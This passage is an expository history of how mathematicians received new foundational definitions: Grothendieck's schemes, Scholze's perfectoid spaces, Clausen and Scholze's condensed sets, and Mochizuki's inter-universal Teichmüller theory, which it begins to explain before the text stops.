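A ring is a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, but not necessarily division. All rings here have a 1 and satisfy ab = ba. Older geometers began with a shape and studied the ring of polynomial functions on it. Grothendieck began with any ring R and built a space, Spec R, on which the elements of R act as functions:

- Points: the points of Spec R are the prime ideals P of R, where "prime" means what it meant for Dedekind's ideals.
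- Closed sets: for each ideal I, the prime ideals that contain I form a closed set.
- Values: the value of f at P is what remains of f when we set everything in P equal to 0. So f vanishes at P exactly when f belongs to P.
- Functions on smaller regions: where f does not vanish we may divide by it, so the functions there are the fractions a/fⁿ. These determine the functions on every other open set by gluing.

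A scheme is a space with a sheaf of rings that looks, near each point, like Spec of some ring. Gluing these pieces is like assembling a manifold from charts. (People have since written the whole definition in Lean.)

For polynomials in x with complex coefficients, each complex number a gives a point, the ideal of polynomials that vanish at a. The value of f there is f(a). The zero ideal is one further point, which lies in no closed set except the whole space and serves as Weil's generic point. Spec Z, the space of the integers, has a point for each prime number and one for the zero ideal. The number 12 is a function on this space. Its value at 5 is 2, since 12 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, and it vanishes at 2 and 3.

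The definition includes the line with two origins. Grothendieck and his co-author Jean Dieudonné were cautious about this at first. In 1960 they called the general object a *préschéma* and reserved *schéma* for those that meet a condition like Hausdorff's. In their 1971 edition, they called the general object a *schéma*.

### Why the points are prime ideals

An ideal is maximal if the only larger ideal containing it is the whole ring. Every maximal ideal is prime, and for polynomials over the complex numbers the maximal ideals correspond exactly to the classical points. Using only maximal ideals would seem simpler.

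The trouble comes from maps. A map of rings from R to S should give a map of spaces from Spec S back to Spec R, just as a map between two shapes turns functions on the second into functions on the first. The natural rule takes a prime ideal P of S to its preimage, the set of elements of R that map into P. This preimage is prime. If bc maps into P, then the product of the images of b and c is in P, so one of those images is in P because P is prime. The preimage is also not the whole ring, since 1 maps to 1, which is not in P.

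The integers Z are a subring of the rational numbers Q. The only prime ideal of Q is the zero ideal, which is maximal because every non-zero rational number has an inverse. Its preimage under the inclusion of Z in Q is the zero ideal of Z. That ideal is prime, because a product of non-zero integers is never 0, but it is not maximal, because the even numbers form a larger ideal that is still not all of Z. If only maximal ideals counted as points, taking preimages would not send the single point of Q to a point of Z. With prime ideals, Spec is functorial, which means that each map of rings gives a map of spaces in the opposite direction, and that composing two ring maps and then applying Spec gives the same result as applying Spec to each and then composing.

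Geometers could overlook this while they worked over a field, because for finitely generated algebras over a field, preimages of maximal ideals are maximal. Similarly, "prime" and "irreducible" agree in the integers but not in every ring.

I think there is also strong evidence that prime ideals are a natural choice and not just one that happens to work. A field has only one prime ideal, so its space is a single point, and any map from R to a field should pick out a point of Spec R. The elements that such a map sends to 0 form a prime ideal, and every prime ideal arises this way. A graduate student could have checked this on the day the definition appeared.

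### A point that remembers a tangent

The parabola y = x² touches the line y = 0 at one point. To find the intersection as a scheme, we impose both equations on the ring of polynomials in x and y over a field k. Setting y = 0 leaves x² = 0, so the resulting ring is k[x]/(x²). Its elements have the form a + bx, with a and b in k, so it has dimension 2 over k. A line that crosses y = 0, such as y = x, gives just k, which has dimension 1.

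Both rings have exactly one prime ideal, so the two intersections look the same as sets of points. The extra dimension records the tangency. Restricting a polynomial f(x) to the doubled point gives f(0) + f′(0)x, which keeps the slope of f at 0 as well as its value. If we work over the complex numbers and move the line to y = c, with c not 0, the ring becomes k[x]/(x² − c), which is two copies of k, one for each crossing. The dimension stays 2 when the two crossings merge.

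Geometers had long counted a point of tangency as two intersections, but the 2 was only a label attached to the point. In scheme theory, the doubled point is itself a space that can be mapped into other spaces.

But schemes also allow a strange kind of function, one that has the value 0 at every point without being the zero function. On the doubled point, which has only one point, x is such a function. Serre's varieties exclude these functions. According to McLarty, Mumford wrote in 1966 that this aspect of schemes was the "most scandalous" when Grothendieck defined them, and later told McLarty that it particularly put Zariski off.

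### Number rings and curves

The same doubled point also appears in arithmetic. Setting t² + 5 = 0 in the ring of polynomials in t with integer coefficients gives the ring Z[√−5]. It contains Z, so its space maps to Spec Z, and we can look at what lies over each prime number.

Over 3, the equation t² + 5 = 0 becomes t² − 1 = 0, which has solutions 1 and −1. So two points lie over 3, the ideals Q and Q′ in the factorisation of 3. Over 2, the equation becomes (t + 1)² = 0. With u = t + 1, the ring is k[u]/(u²), where k is the field with two elements. This is the ring of the parabola and its tangent line, which is why 2 factors as P·P. Over 11, the equation has no solution, and there is one point, whose functions take values in the field with 121 elements. The parabola over the real numbers behaves in the same three ways above y = 1, y = 0 and y = −1.

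Mathematicians had noticed the likeness between number rings and curves long before schemes. Dedekind and Heinrich Weber studied curves through their rings of functions in the nineteenth century, and Weil wrote to his sister in 1940 about the "bridge" between numbers and functions. Schemes made number rings and curves cases of a single definition. That definition has no clause about tangency or about primes that factor as squares, so it passes the test that "milkshake or Saturn" fails.

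Schemes also merged two meanings of "over". A variety could be over a field, meaning that its equations had coefficients in the field, or it could vary over a space of parameters. Grothendieck treated both as a map from one scheme to another. For example, the equation X² + Y² = 3 gives a scheme over Spec Z, and the part over 5 includes the solution (3, 3), since 9 + 9 − 3 is divisible by 5. An integer solution would be a map from Spec Z back into the scheme, and there is none. McLarty thinks this treatment of "over" was probably decisive for the success of schemes. It suited Weil's conjectures, which compare one set of equations over many different fields.

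### Complaints

In a lecture in Paris before the Second World War, Wolfgang Krull had proposed taking all the prime ideals of any ring as points. The audience laughed, and he dropped the idea. Grothendieck recalled that for years many of his colleagues thought schemes "not serious". Mumford remembers that Weil "radiated cynicism about anyone else's abstractions". Even Serre, who supplied most of the starting points, thought the rings should meet some condition that kept them from being too large.

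Dieudonné and Laurent Schwartz, who taught Grothendieck at Nancy, held back his "immoderate taste for extreme generality", according to Inference's *A Country Known Only by Name*. Dieudonné then helped him turn Serre's 80-page paper into a treatise of about a thousand pages, *Éléments de géométrie algébrique* (Grothendieck and Dieudonné, 1960). They declined to give an "intuitive" introduction and warned, in a passage that McLarty translates, that readers would have trouble getting used to the language, as they themselves had, and that knowing classical algebraic geometry could get in the way.

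Most of this testimony comes from supporters of schemes, decades later, so it may exaggerate the resistance. Whatever Zariski thought of functions that vanish everywhere without being 0, he invited Grothendieck to Harvard in 1958. The complaint about length was fair, because a reader in 1960 had to do a lot of work to learn the theory, and the theorem that was supposed to justify that work had not yet been proved.

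### The payoff, early and late

The first good evidence came within a few years and had little to do with Weil's conjectures. Around 1900 the Italian geometers had studied how curves on a surface move in continuous families. They measured the freedom of movement by a number q, leaving out the movements that rational functions produce. In every example q equalled another number, now written h¹, which one can compute from the functions on the surface. Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi argued for years over whether they had a proof. W. V. D. Hodge eventually proved the equality for complex surfaces, but his proof used analysis and did not apply in characteristic p.

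Grothendieck defined a space, the Picard scheme, by a universal property: maps into it from any scheme T correspond to families, parameterized by T, of the objects that the Italians were moving around. Its dimension is q. A map from the doubled point into a space is a point together with a tangent direction, so taking T to be the doubled point gives the tangent directions of the Picard scheme, which form a space of dimension h¹. The old conjecture therefore holds exactly when the Picard scheme has no non-zero functions with a power equal to zero. In characteristic 0 it never has any, because it is a group and a general theorem rules them out for groups. In characteristic p it sometimes has them, and then the conjecture is false. Mumford, who ran a seminar on this with Grothendieck and John Tate in 1961, considers it an unmatched example of abstract ideas solving an old and concrete problem.

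This is better evidence than a new theorem about schemes would have been, because the problem was half a century old, nobody had invented schemes to solve it, and the solution explains why the equality holds in some cases and fails in others. In 1962 Serre told the International Congress of Mathematicians that he used "algebraic geometry" to mean the theory of schemes, as people had for several years.

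The theory of holes that Weil needed took longer. On a curve, the open sets of a scheme leave out only finitely many points, so they are far too big to detect a loop. In 1958 Serre used unbranched coverings in place of small open sets. One such covering is the map that sends w to w², away from 0. The function z has no square root on the plane without 0, but on the covering its square root is w. With these coverings, Serre got the one-dimensional part of the cohomology. Grothendieck, who heard Serre present this, told him at once that it would work in every dimension. Serre was "absolutely unconvinced", but Grothendieck had persuaded him within months. Grothendieck and his collaborators built étale cohomology on this idea during the 1960s, and it gave them every part of Weil's conjectures except the Riemann hypothesis.

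Pierre Deligne, a former student of Grothendieck, published a proof of that last part in 1974, fourteen years after the first volume of the treatise. In 1983 Gerd Faltings proved Louis Mordell's 1922 conjecture that a curve with rational coefficients has only finitely many rational points if its complex solutions form a surface with at least two handles. Mumford says this conjecture was one of Weil's original reasons for wanting to merge geometry with number theory. Faltings worked with families of varieties over number rings and their reductions modulo primes, which mathematicians by then ordinarily described using schemes.

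### Whether schemes were necessary

A sceptic can reply that good mathematicians would have proved these theorems without schemes, and for some of them this is plainly right. Weil proved the case of curves before schemes existed. In 1960 Bernard Dwork used p-adic analysis instead of étale cohomology to prove, for varieties of every dimension, Weil's conjecture that N_s is a sum of powers. After Faltings proved Mordell's conjecture, Paul Vojta found a quite different proof, which Enrico Bombieri simplified in 1990 until it needed little beyond older methods.

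Deligne's proof is mixed evidence for the value of schemes. Grothendieck had hoped to deduce the Riemann hypothesis from some general "standard conjectures", which nobody had proved when McLarty wrote in 2003. Deligne avoided them with a difficult geometric argument. In a letter quoted in The Big Questions' *The Generalist* (2014), Serre later asked Grothendieck whether he had come to see that his method of slowly building up theory around a problem was "powerless" against questions of this type. So schemes alone did not produce the theorem. But Deligne's argument uses étale cohomology, and every known proof in higher dimensions needs a cohomology theory of this sort. One could set up étale cohomology just for varieties over a field, but the standard proofs of its main theorems use rings much larger than Serre's varieties allow.

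The problem may also deserve some of the credit that usually goes to the definition. Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, credits Weil's conjectures with driving much of the field's progress over the following decades, and with so many able people working on one target, they might have succeeded with clumsier tools. The Italian problem is a better test of whether schemes were needed, because people worked on it for decades without them. Enriques had the right idea in 1938, when he argued that small movements of a curve could be extended to higher and higher order. Mumford judges that Enriques could not turn this idea into a proof because he lacked the theory of schemes.

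If Grothendieck had not defined schemes, somebody else probably would have. Serre said in 1995 that no one invented them. André Martineau had remarked that Serre's arguments worked for any ring if one used all the prime ideals. Cartier then proposed an equivalent definition, but left it out of his dissertation to keep the preliminaries short. Krull had the points and the topology some twenty years earlier, but he had no sheaves and, as far as McLarty can tell, no problem that called for such generality. His audience therefore had little to judge the idea by.

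## Perfectoid spaces and condensed sets: fast acceptance, later revision

Geometers took years to accept schemes, but perfectoid spaces caught on faster. Peter Scholze was still a doctoral student when he described them at a conference in 2011. Jackson writes in *The Work of Peter Scholze*, an account of his 2018 Fields Medal, that researchers around the world quickly embraced them as "just the right notion". In 2019 Scholze and Dustin Clausen proposed condensed sets as a replacement for topological spaces. That definition also spread quickly, but within about five years they were working with a different version.

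### The p-adic numbers

For a prime p, two whole numbers are p-adically close if a high power of p divides their difference. When p = 2, the number 3 is closer to 1027 than to 67, because 1027 − 3 = 2¹⁰ and 67 − 3 = 2⁶. The p-adic size of p is 1/p, and a whole number that p does not divide has size 1. The field Q_p of p-adic numbers fills the gaps between the rational numbers for this notion of size, as the real numbers do for the usual one. A p-adic number of size at most 1 has an expansion a₀ + a₁p + a₂p² + …, with digits from 0 to p − 1.

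The field F_p((t)) looks very similar to Q_p. Its elements are power series in t, with coefficients modulo p and perhaps finitely many negative powers of t. But addition in F_p((t)) doesn't involve carrying, as it does in Q_p. Adding 1 to itself p times in Q_p carries a 1 into the next place and gives p, but in F_p((t)) it gives 0. So F_p((t)) has characteristic p, unlike Q_p, which has characteristic 0.

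Many problems are easier in characteristic p because the map x ↦ x^p, called Frobenius, preserves addition as well as multiplication there. It preserves addition because p divides every term in the expansion of (x + y)^p except x^p and y^p, so (x + y)^p = x^p + y^p. Scholze wanted to move problems about Q_p to this easier setting.

### The definition of a perfectoid field

In *Perfectoid Spaces*, Scholze (2011) defines a perfectoid field as a field K with a notion of size that meets four conditions. We also assume that p has size less than 1.

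- Rank one: sizes are real numbers, with |xy| = |x||y| and |x + y| no greater than the larger of |x| and |y|.
- Complete: if the terms of a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence converges in K.
- Non-discrete: some elements have sizes below 1 but as close to 1 as we like.
- Frobenius is surjective modulo p: every element of size at most 1 is a pth power plus p times an element of size at most 1.

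Q_p fails only the third condition, because its non-zero sizes are the powers of p and none lies strictly between 1/p and 1. It meets the fourth because every digit from 0 to p − 1 is its own pth power modulo p.

Another field fails only the fourth condition. It is the completion of the field obtained from Q₃ by adjoining √3, its square root, the square root of that, and so on. The sizes of these roots, 3^(−1/2), 3^(−1/4) and so on, approach 1. But √3 is not a cube plus a multiple of 3, because the number cubed would have size 3^(−1/6), and every nonzero size in this field is 3 to a power whose denominator is a power of 2.

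The standard perfectoid field is obtained by adjoining p^(1/p), p^(1/p²) and all further p-power roots of p to Q_p, and then completing. Modulo p, an element of size at most 1 is a finite sum of terms c·p^(a/pⁿ), where c is a digit. Each term is the pth power of c·p^(a/pⁿ⁺¹), and Frobenius is additive modulo p, so the sum is also a pth power.

### Tilting

Every perfectoid field K has a *tilt* K♭, which is a perfectoid field of characteristic p. An element of the tilt is a sequence (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) in K in which each term is the pth power of the next. Sequences are multiplied term by term. Adding them term by term usually doesn't preserve the pth-power condition, so the ith term of x + y is instead the limit of (xᵢ₊ₙ + yᵢ₊ₙ)^(pⁿ) as n grows. When we add p copies of (1, 1, 1, …), each term of the sum is the limit of p^(pⁿ), which is 0 because high powers of p are p-adically small. K♭ therefore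 has characteristic p even when K has characteristic 0.

In the standard example, let t be the sequence (p, p^(1/p), p^(1/p²), …). The tilt K♭ is then F_p((t)) with all p-power roots of t adjoined, again completed, so tilting replaces the number p by the variable t. If we take the elements of size at most 1 in each field, then set p = 0 in K and t = 0 in K♭, we get the same ring.

Applying the same recipe to Q_p shows why the non-discreteness condition matters. Very few p-adic numbers have p-power roots of every order in Q_p, so the recipe produces just the field with p elements and loses almost everything about Q_p.

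Going back from K♭ to K takes more care, because replacing t by p is ambiguous. Scholze's survey *Perfectoid Spaces* (2013) uses the example X² − 7tX + t⁵. For p = 3, this is the same polynomial as X² − tX + t⁵, since 7 and 1 are equal modulo 3. But replacing t by 3 in the two expressions gives different polynomials, X² − 21X + 243 and X² − 3X + 243. The solution is to take p-power roots of t before replacing t by p. In characteristic p, the roots of X² − 7t^(1/pⁿ)X + t^(5/pⁿ) generate the same field for every n. After t is replaced by p, the ambiguity shrinks as n grows, and from some n on the resulting fields over K all agree.

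Jean-Marc Fontaine and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger had found the one-variable case in the late 1970s. Their theorem implies that Q_p with all p-power roots of p adjoined has the same absolute Galois group as F_p((t)). The absolute Galois group of a field is the group of symmetries of the solutions of all polynomial equations in one unknown over that field. Scholze proved the same for every perfectoid field and its tilt, and then went on to equations in several unknowns. He defined perfectoid algebras, which are complete rings over K that meet a similar Frobenius condition, and showed that those over K correspond exactly to those over K♭. Perfectoid spaces come from gluing the spaces of these rings together, much as schemes come from gluing pieces Spec R. (Others have since written the definition in Lean.)

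### An immediate theorem

In his first paper, Scholze also proved new cases of the weight-monodromy conjecture, which Pierre Deligne had made in 1970. The conjecture concerns the étale cohomology of smooth projective varieties over fields such as Q_p. If a variety stays smooth when we reduce its equations modulo p, then by Weil's Riemann hypothesis, Frobenius acts on the cohomology in degree i with eigenvalues of absolute value q^(i/2), where q is the size of the residue field. If the reduction has singularities, other absolute values q^(j/2) can appear, and the cohomology splits into pieces Vⱼ, one for each j. A monodromy operator N sends Vⱼ to Vⱼ₋₂. Deligne conjectured that applying N k times maps Vᵢ₊ₖ one to one onto Vᵢ₋ₖ, for every k.

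For example, the first cohomology of an elliptic curve has dimension 2. If the curve stays smooth modulo p, all of the cohomology lies in V₁ and N is zero. If the curve acquires a node, V₂ and V₀ each have dimension 1, and N maps V₂ isomorphically onto V₀.

Deligne had proved the conjecture in characteristic p. Over p-adic fields, mathematicians knew it for varieties of dimension at most 2 and in various special cases, but not even for all hypersurfaces (shapes in projective space that a single equation defines). Scholze's argument for a hypersurface X starts from a map π that takes projective space over K♭ to projective space over K. The obvious plan is to apply Deligne's theorem to the preimage of X, but no finite set of equations describes that preimage. If X is the line x₀ + x₁ + x₂ = 0, its preimage is the limit of the curves

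x₀^(pⁿ) + x₁^(pⁿ) + x₂^(pⁿ) = 0,

whose degrees grow without bound. It looks like a fractal. Scholze's solution was to thicken X slightly and find an honest hypersurface Y inside the preimage of the thickened version. The cohomology of X embeds in that of Y, and Deligne's theorem applies to Y.

The same method works for complete intersections in projective space and in similar spaces called toric varieties. Complete intersections are shapes that can be defined by equations that each reduce the dimension by one. The method doesn't work for all shapes, because nobody knows how to approximate the fractal in general. Michael Rapoport still counted the general conjecture as open in *The work of Peter Scholze* (2019). According to Scholze's survey, the theory's original aim was to prove the whole conjecture, so perfectoid spaces only partly achieved their purpose.

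### Why acceptance took months

Participants in a seminar at Bonn worked through an early version of the paper in the summer of 2011. Scholze lectured near Paris on *Perfectoid Spaces and the Weight-Monodromy Conjecture* on 3 November, and the version of the paper with the results above is dated 22 November. Readers who doubted the new spaces could therefore look immediately at a theorem about ordinary varieties that can be stated without perfectoid spaces, whereas Grothendieck's readers in 1960 had no comparable theorem.

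The ingredients were also familiar. In *Singularities in mixed characteristic. The perfectoid approach* (2018), Yves André traces perfectoid fields back to John Tate's work on Galois cohomology. Roland Huber had already built the theory of adic spaces that Scholze needed for the geometry. Most importantly, Gerd Faltings had proved the almost purity theorem, a central step in his work on p-adic Hodge theory, which compares cohomology theories of p-adic varieties.

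Almost purity is about ramification, as when the ideal (2) factors as P·P in Z[√−5]. For odd p, adjoining √p to the field Q_p(p^(1/pⁿ)) gives the same extension as adjoining a root of X² − p^(1/pⁿ), because p^(1/pⁿ) and p differ by a square factor. This polynomial and its derivative 2X generate an ideal that contains p^(1/pⁿ). If the ideal contained 1, there would be no ramification. As n grows, the size of p^(1/pⁿ) approaches 1, so in the limit the ramification is negligible, or "almost" zero.

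This is quick to see in characteristic p. If multiplying by t^N kills all the ramification, then undoing Frobenius shows that t^(N/p) kills it too, and so does t^(N/p²), and so on. Tilting carries the result back to characteristic 0. Scholze's version of the theorem drops a technical hypothesis about how a space reduces modulo p, and he describes the proof as much easier than the earlier one. For readers who knew how hard Faltings's theorem was, this was probably as persuasive as the new theorem on weights.

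Earlier work also gave evidence that the definition of a perfectoid field was natural. Ofer Gabber and Lorenzo Ramero had studied "deeply ramified" fields, over which every finite extension has almost no ramification. They proved that a field with a non-discrete notion of size is deeply ramified exactly when Frobenius is surjective modulo p. This equivalence, published before Scholze used the word "perfectoid", is far from obvious because it relates a condition on a single map to a condition on all of the field's finite extensions.

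Then Kiran Kedlaya told Scholze about related work with Ruochuan Liu. In Scholze's account, they had proved that a perfectoid algebra and its tilt have matching finite étale extensions (roughly, finite unramified ones), but had not found the correspondence between the algebras themselves, the general almost purity theorem or the application to weights. Kedlaya also improved Scholze's paper by suggesting a more elementary proof of the theorem on Galois groups and pointing out how to remove a finiteness condition that the first version imposed in some places.

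This agreement counts in favour of the definition, but it was not fully independent, because both groups were building on Fontaine's constructions. The agreement between Whitney's two notions of a manifold was not fully independent either.

Social factors also helped. Jackson partly credits Scholze's clear lectures and his kindness. Barany's *Practice Makes Perfectoid* (2024) compares the early years of perfectoid theory with those of Laurent Schwartz's distributions, and stresses that concepts depend on expectations and communities. A lecturer's charm can get people to read a proof but has no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

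### Uses beyond the original aim

A notion designed to prove one conjecture might be gerrymandered. The best answer to that worry is what people did with perfectoid spaces afterwards:

- By March 2013, Scholze had extended p-adic Hodge theory from algebraic varieties to rigid-analytic ones, p-adic counterparts of complex manifolds. Tate had conjectured in 1966 that this should be possible.
- The same survey restated a duality between two families of Rapoport–Zink spaces, which Faltings had proved, as an isomorphism of perfectoid spaces. Earlier formulations had been ad hoc.
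- By February 2014, when the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Perfectoid Spaces and their Applications* brought researchers together in Berkeley, Scholze had attached Galois representations to torsion classes in the cohomology of many locally symmetric spaces. Wedhorn (2019), in *On the work of Peter Scholze*, connects this with a conjecture of Avner Ash in the Langlands program.
- In 2016, André and Bhargav Bhatt used perfectoid methods to prove Melvin Hochster's direct summand conjecture.
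- By 2019, Kęstutis Česnavičius had used them to prove a purity conjecture about the Brauer groups of schemes.
- In February 2021, Laurent Fargues and Scholze posted a 350-page paper on the Langlands program, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *New Shape Opens ‘Wormhole’ Between Numbers and Geometry* (2021). It relies heavily on perfectoid spaces.

Some of these uses count more than others. Scholze found the first unsurprising, since almost purity was already the key to Faltings's approach. Hochster's conjecture is a much better test, because its statement involves no p-adic numbers, Galois groups or topology, and algebraists had worked on it for decades. The conjecture is that if a regular ring R (the algebraic counterpart of a space without singular points) sits inside a larger ring S that is finite over it, then some R-linear map from S to R fixes every element of R. Ana Caraiani, a collaborator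 of Scholze's, told Quanta Magazine (2016) that his structures find applications nobody predicted "just because they were the right objects to think about".

Others have also built on the original argument. *Perfectoid covers of abelian varieties and the weight-monodromy conjecture* (2023) adapts it to abelian varieties, and *A motivic approach to rational p-adic cohomologies* (2025) extends it to a p-adic version of the conjecture.

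### What was wrong with topological groups

Condensed sets address the more basic problem of doing algebra with groups and rings that carry a topology. The real numbers can be given the discrete topology, in which every set is open, or their usual topology. The identity map from the first version to the second respects addition and is continuous.

Its kernel, the set of elements it sends to 0, contains only 0. Its cokernel, the target divided by the image, is also zero because the map hits every real number. For ordinary abelian groups, these two facts would make the map an isomorphism. But the inverse map is not continuous, since {0} is open in the discrete reals and not in the usual ones. So the two topological groups differ, even though the kernel and cokernel are both zero.

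Algebraists want to work in an abelian category, where a map with zero kernel and zero cokernel is always an isomorphism. Scholze (2026) observes in *Lectures on Condensed Mathematics* that the example isn't pathological, because any reasonable theory should include both groups and the map between them. The defect also causes practical trouble. For instance, an exact sequence of groups with a continuous action does not always give the long exact sequence of cohomology groups that people use in calculations.

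The remedy is to describe a space by the maps into it from simple test spaces. The test spaces are profinite sets, which are limits of finite sets. One example is the Cantor set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Another is N ∪ {∞}, the natural numbers together with a limit point. A condensed set T assigns a set T(S) to each profinite set S, and a map from T(S) to T(S′) to each continuous map from S′ to S, subject to three conditions:

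- T(∅) has exactly one element.
- An element of T on a disjoint union S₁ ⊔ S₂ is a pair, one element from T(S₁) and one from T(S₂).
- If S′ maps onto S, then an element of T(S) is the same as an element of T(S′) that is compatible with the gluing, in the sense that it agrees wherever two points of S′ lie over the same point of S.

A topological space X gives a condensed set T, where T(S) is the set of continuous maps from S to X. If S is a single point, T(S) is the set of points of X. If S is N ∪ {∞}, an element of T(S) is a convergent sequence together with a limit. Binary expansions map the Cantor set onto the interval from 0 to 1, and the third condition glues 0.0111… to 0.1000…, so these totally disconnected test spaces are enough to describe a continuous line.

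As condensed groups, the two versions of the real numbers have a non-zero cokernel Q. Q(S) consists of the continuous real functions on S, where two functions count as equal if their difference is locally constant. On a single point every function is constant, so Q(point) = 0. On N ∪ {∞}, the function that sends n to 1/n and ∞ to 0 is continuous but not constant near ∞, so it gives a non-zero element. Q therefore has only one point but isn't zero, which makes it similar to the function x on the doubled point in scheme theory.

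Condensed abelian groups form an abelian category that satisfies the same Grothendieck axioms as ordinary abelian groups. For compactly generated spaces, which include all metric spaces, the maps between the corresponding condensed sets are exactly the continuous maps between the spaces.

### How condensed sets spread

The definition of condensed sets existed before anybody thought it important. Bhatt and Scholze wrote it down in passing in a 2013 paper, without naming the objects, and Scholze considered them a "weird aspect of the story". According to Quanta Magazine's *Two Researchers Are Rebuilding Mathematics From the Ground Up* (2026), Clausen had arrived at the same objects for other reasons. He moved to Bonn in 2018 and persuaded Scholze to study them seriously. Scholze began lecturing on them in April 2019 and posted 77 pages of notes in May.

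The notes ended with a new proof of coherent duality, a broad generalisation of Serre's duality theorem in algebraic geometry. The earlier proof was long and roundabout. In the new one, once the general machinery is in place, the only computation is for the affine line. Johan Commelin, who ran a reading group on the notes in Freiburg, says this proof gave people all over the world a reason to organise such groups. He doubts that anyone in his group understood all the details.

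That is weaker evidence than perfectoid spaces had equally soon after their introduction. Coherent duality was already a theorem, and a short proof that relies on new machinery may just have moved the work into the machinery. Scholze concedes that in any particular situation people usually knew how to handle a topology on a ring. Ravi Vakil of Stanford says Clausen and Scholze solved "a problem we didn't know we had". By 2019 Scholze also had a Fields Medal, which surely helped persuade busy people to read notes they found hard to follow.

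Scholze judges a definition by whether it makes interesting theorems easy to state and prove. The new proof of duality counts in favour of condensed sets by that standard, but in 2026 he was still unsure how widely people would use them.

### Pyknotic sets

Clark Barwick and Peter Haine reached almost the same notion as Clausen and Scholze in the same spring. In *Pyknotic objects, I. Basic notions* (2019), they wanted to describe certain sheaves on a scheme as continuous representations, which required categories that carry a topology. They called their objects pyknotic, from a Greek word for "dense", and learned of Clausen and Scholze's work while developing them.

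The two versions differ in how they handle a problem of size. There are too many profinite sets to form a set, so a rule that covers all of them is awkward for set theory. Clausen and Scholze first use only profinite sets below some size limit, then let the limit grow. Barwick and Haine use a single fixed limit, which they get by assuming the existence of a very large kind of cardinal number that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove to exist.

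The choice determines whether the definition includes the space with two points, 0 and 1, whose only open sets are the empty set and the whole space. Every map into this space is continuous, so its value on a test space S is the collection of all subsets of S, and no bounded collection of test spaces determines it. The space is therefore pyknotic but not condensed. By including it, Barwick and Haine get a topos, a better-behaved category than the one condensed sets form. They expect the pyknotic objects that arise in serious applications to be condensed as well.

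The coincidence supports the core of the definition but not its handling of size, on which the two pairs disagreed. The agreement also had a common source, since Barwick and Haine started from Bhatt and Scholze's 2013 work. They credit Clausen with understanding the importance of these objects many years before they began.

### The move to light condensed sets

In a lecture course that began in late 2023, Clausen and Scholze changed the test spaces. Rodríguez Camargo's *Notes on Solid Geometry* (2026) sets out the new version. A profinite set is *light* if it is metrizable, meaning that its topology comes from a distance function. Equivalently, it is the limit of a sequence of finite sets. Every non-empty light profinite set is a continuous image of the Cantor set, so up to isomorphism there are few enough of them to form a set, which removes the problem of size. A light condensed set is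 defined like a condensed set, but with only light profinite sets as test spaces.

The revision also has a purely mathematical advantage. If A and B are light condensed abelian groups and A maps onto B, then every convergent sequence in B, together with its limit, is the image of a convergent sequence in A. The original version lacks this property because its test spaces include very large spaces such as the Stone–Čech compactification of the natural numbers, in which every convergent sequence is eventually constant. This space maps onto N ∪ {∞}, but the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, which converges to ∞ there, is not the image of a convergent sequence.

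Clausen and Scholze needed this property for analytic rings, which are condensed rings with a notion of which modules count as complete. According to Rodríguez Camargo, analytic rings are much easier to construct in the light setting, where one can often specify them by saying which sequences should be summable. The earlier construction of "liquid" real vector spaces, whose main theorem others checked in Lean, took a lot of effort.

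In the original theory, arbitrary products of condensed abelian groups preserve exact sequences, but the light version guarantees this only for countable products. It also doesn't represent very large compact spaces faithfully. Rodríguez Camargo argues that nearly all the spaces that matter in geometry and analysis are metrizable, at least locally, but adds that readers should take this "with a grain of salt", since the spectra of rings are interesting too.

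Other mathematicians have followed. *Localization and coalescence of condensed ringed spaces* (2026) uses only light profinite sets, citing the problem of size. *Analytic de Rham stacks of Fargues-Fontaine curves* (2025), which Scholze co-wrote, works in the light setting but still cites papers based on the original setting, so it has to justify using their results.

A careful reader in 2019 could have spotted the size problem, because Scholze's notes discuss it right after the definition. The advantage that light condensed sets have with convergent sequences was harder to see. Its proof takes less than a page, but nobody had much reason to look for it until people were trying to build analytic rings. The 2026 edition of Scholze's lectures keeps the original definition and mentions the light one in a footnote. But the theory of analytic stacks, on which he and Clausen are writing a book,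 uses light condensed sets.

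## Inter-universal Teichmüller theory: a framework its readers could not agree on

Clausen and Scholze revised condensed sets as people began to use them, but Shinichi Mochizuki, of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto, released his framework all at once. In August 2012 he put four papers on his website, about 600 pages in all, in which he set out inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) and claimed to prove the abc conjecture with it. The forum thread *Shinichi Mochizuki's ABC Conjecture and Replication Crisis in Maths* quotes the number theorist Jordan Ellenberg, who wrote that it felt like reading "a paper from the future, or from outer space".

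Inter-universal Teichmüller theory is the closest human case to a machine producing a finished theory in its own vocabulary. Mochizuki's readers still disagree about whether the theory proves anything, even though they respected his earlier work and could question him in person, advantages that a machine's readers may lack.

### The promised theorem

The radical of a whole number n, written rad(n), is the product of the different primes that divide n. So rad(72) = 2·3 = 6. Take positive whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor and a + b = c. Usually rad(abc) is larger than c, but not always. For 5 + 27 = 32, it is 2·3·5 = 30. A more extreme case is

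2 + 3¹⁰·109 = 23⁵,

where c is 6,436,343 and the radical is only 2·3·109·23 = 15,042. Here c is about the radical to the power 1.63.

David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé conjectured in 1985 that such cases are rare, in the sense that for every ε > 0 only finitely many triples have c > rad(abc)^(1+ε). The conjecture would be false without the ε, because the triples 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ all have c > rad(abc). The middle number is divisible by 8, so its radical is at most a quarter of it. The radical of 9ⁿ is 3, so rad(abc) is less than ¾·9ⁿ.

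The abc conjecture implies that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has only finitely many solutions with n at least 4 and no common factor. The radical of the product xⁿyⁿzⁿ is at most xyz, which is less than z³. With ε = 0.3, the radical to the power 1.3 is less than z^3.9, and so less than zⁿ. Every solution is therefore one of the finitely many exceptions the conjecture allows. The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs* slightly overstated this result when it credited abc with an immediate proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says there are no solutions at all. Still, readers can see the conjecture's value without learning Mochizuki's theory.

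### Hodge theaters, Frobenioids and links

The proof strategy replaces a triple (a, b, c) with an elliptic curve, such as y² = x(x − a)(x + b). Apart from 2, the curve's bad primes are those dividing abc. Each bad prime v has a number q_v whose size is determined by the highest power of v dividing abc. The abc conjecture then becomes a bound on the total size of the q_v in terms of the bad primes and the ramification of the number field.

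Mochizuki introduced a large vocabulary to prove such a bound. The short glosses below mostly follow Scholze and Stix, in *Why abc is still a conjecture*, who warn that they simplify radically:

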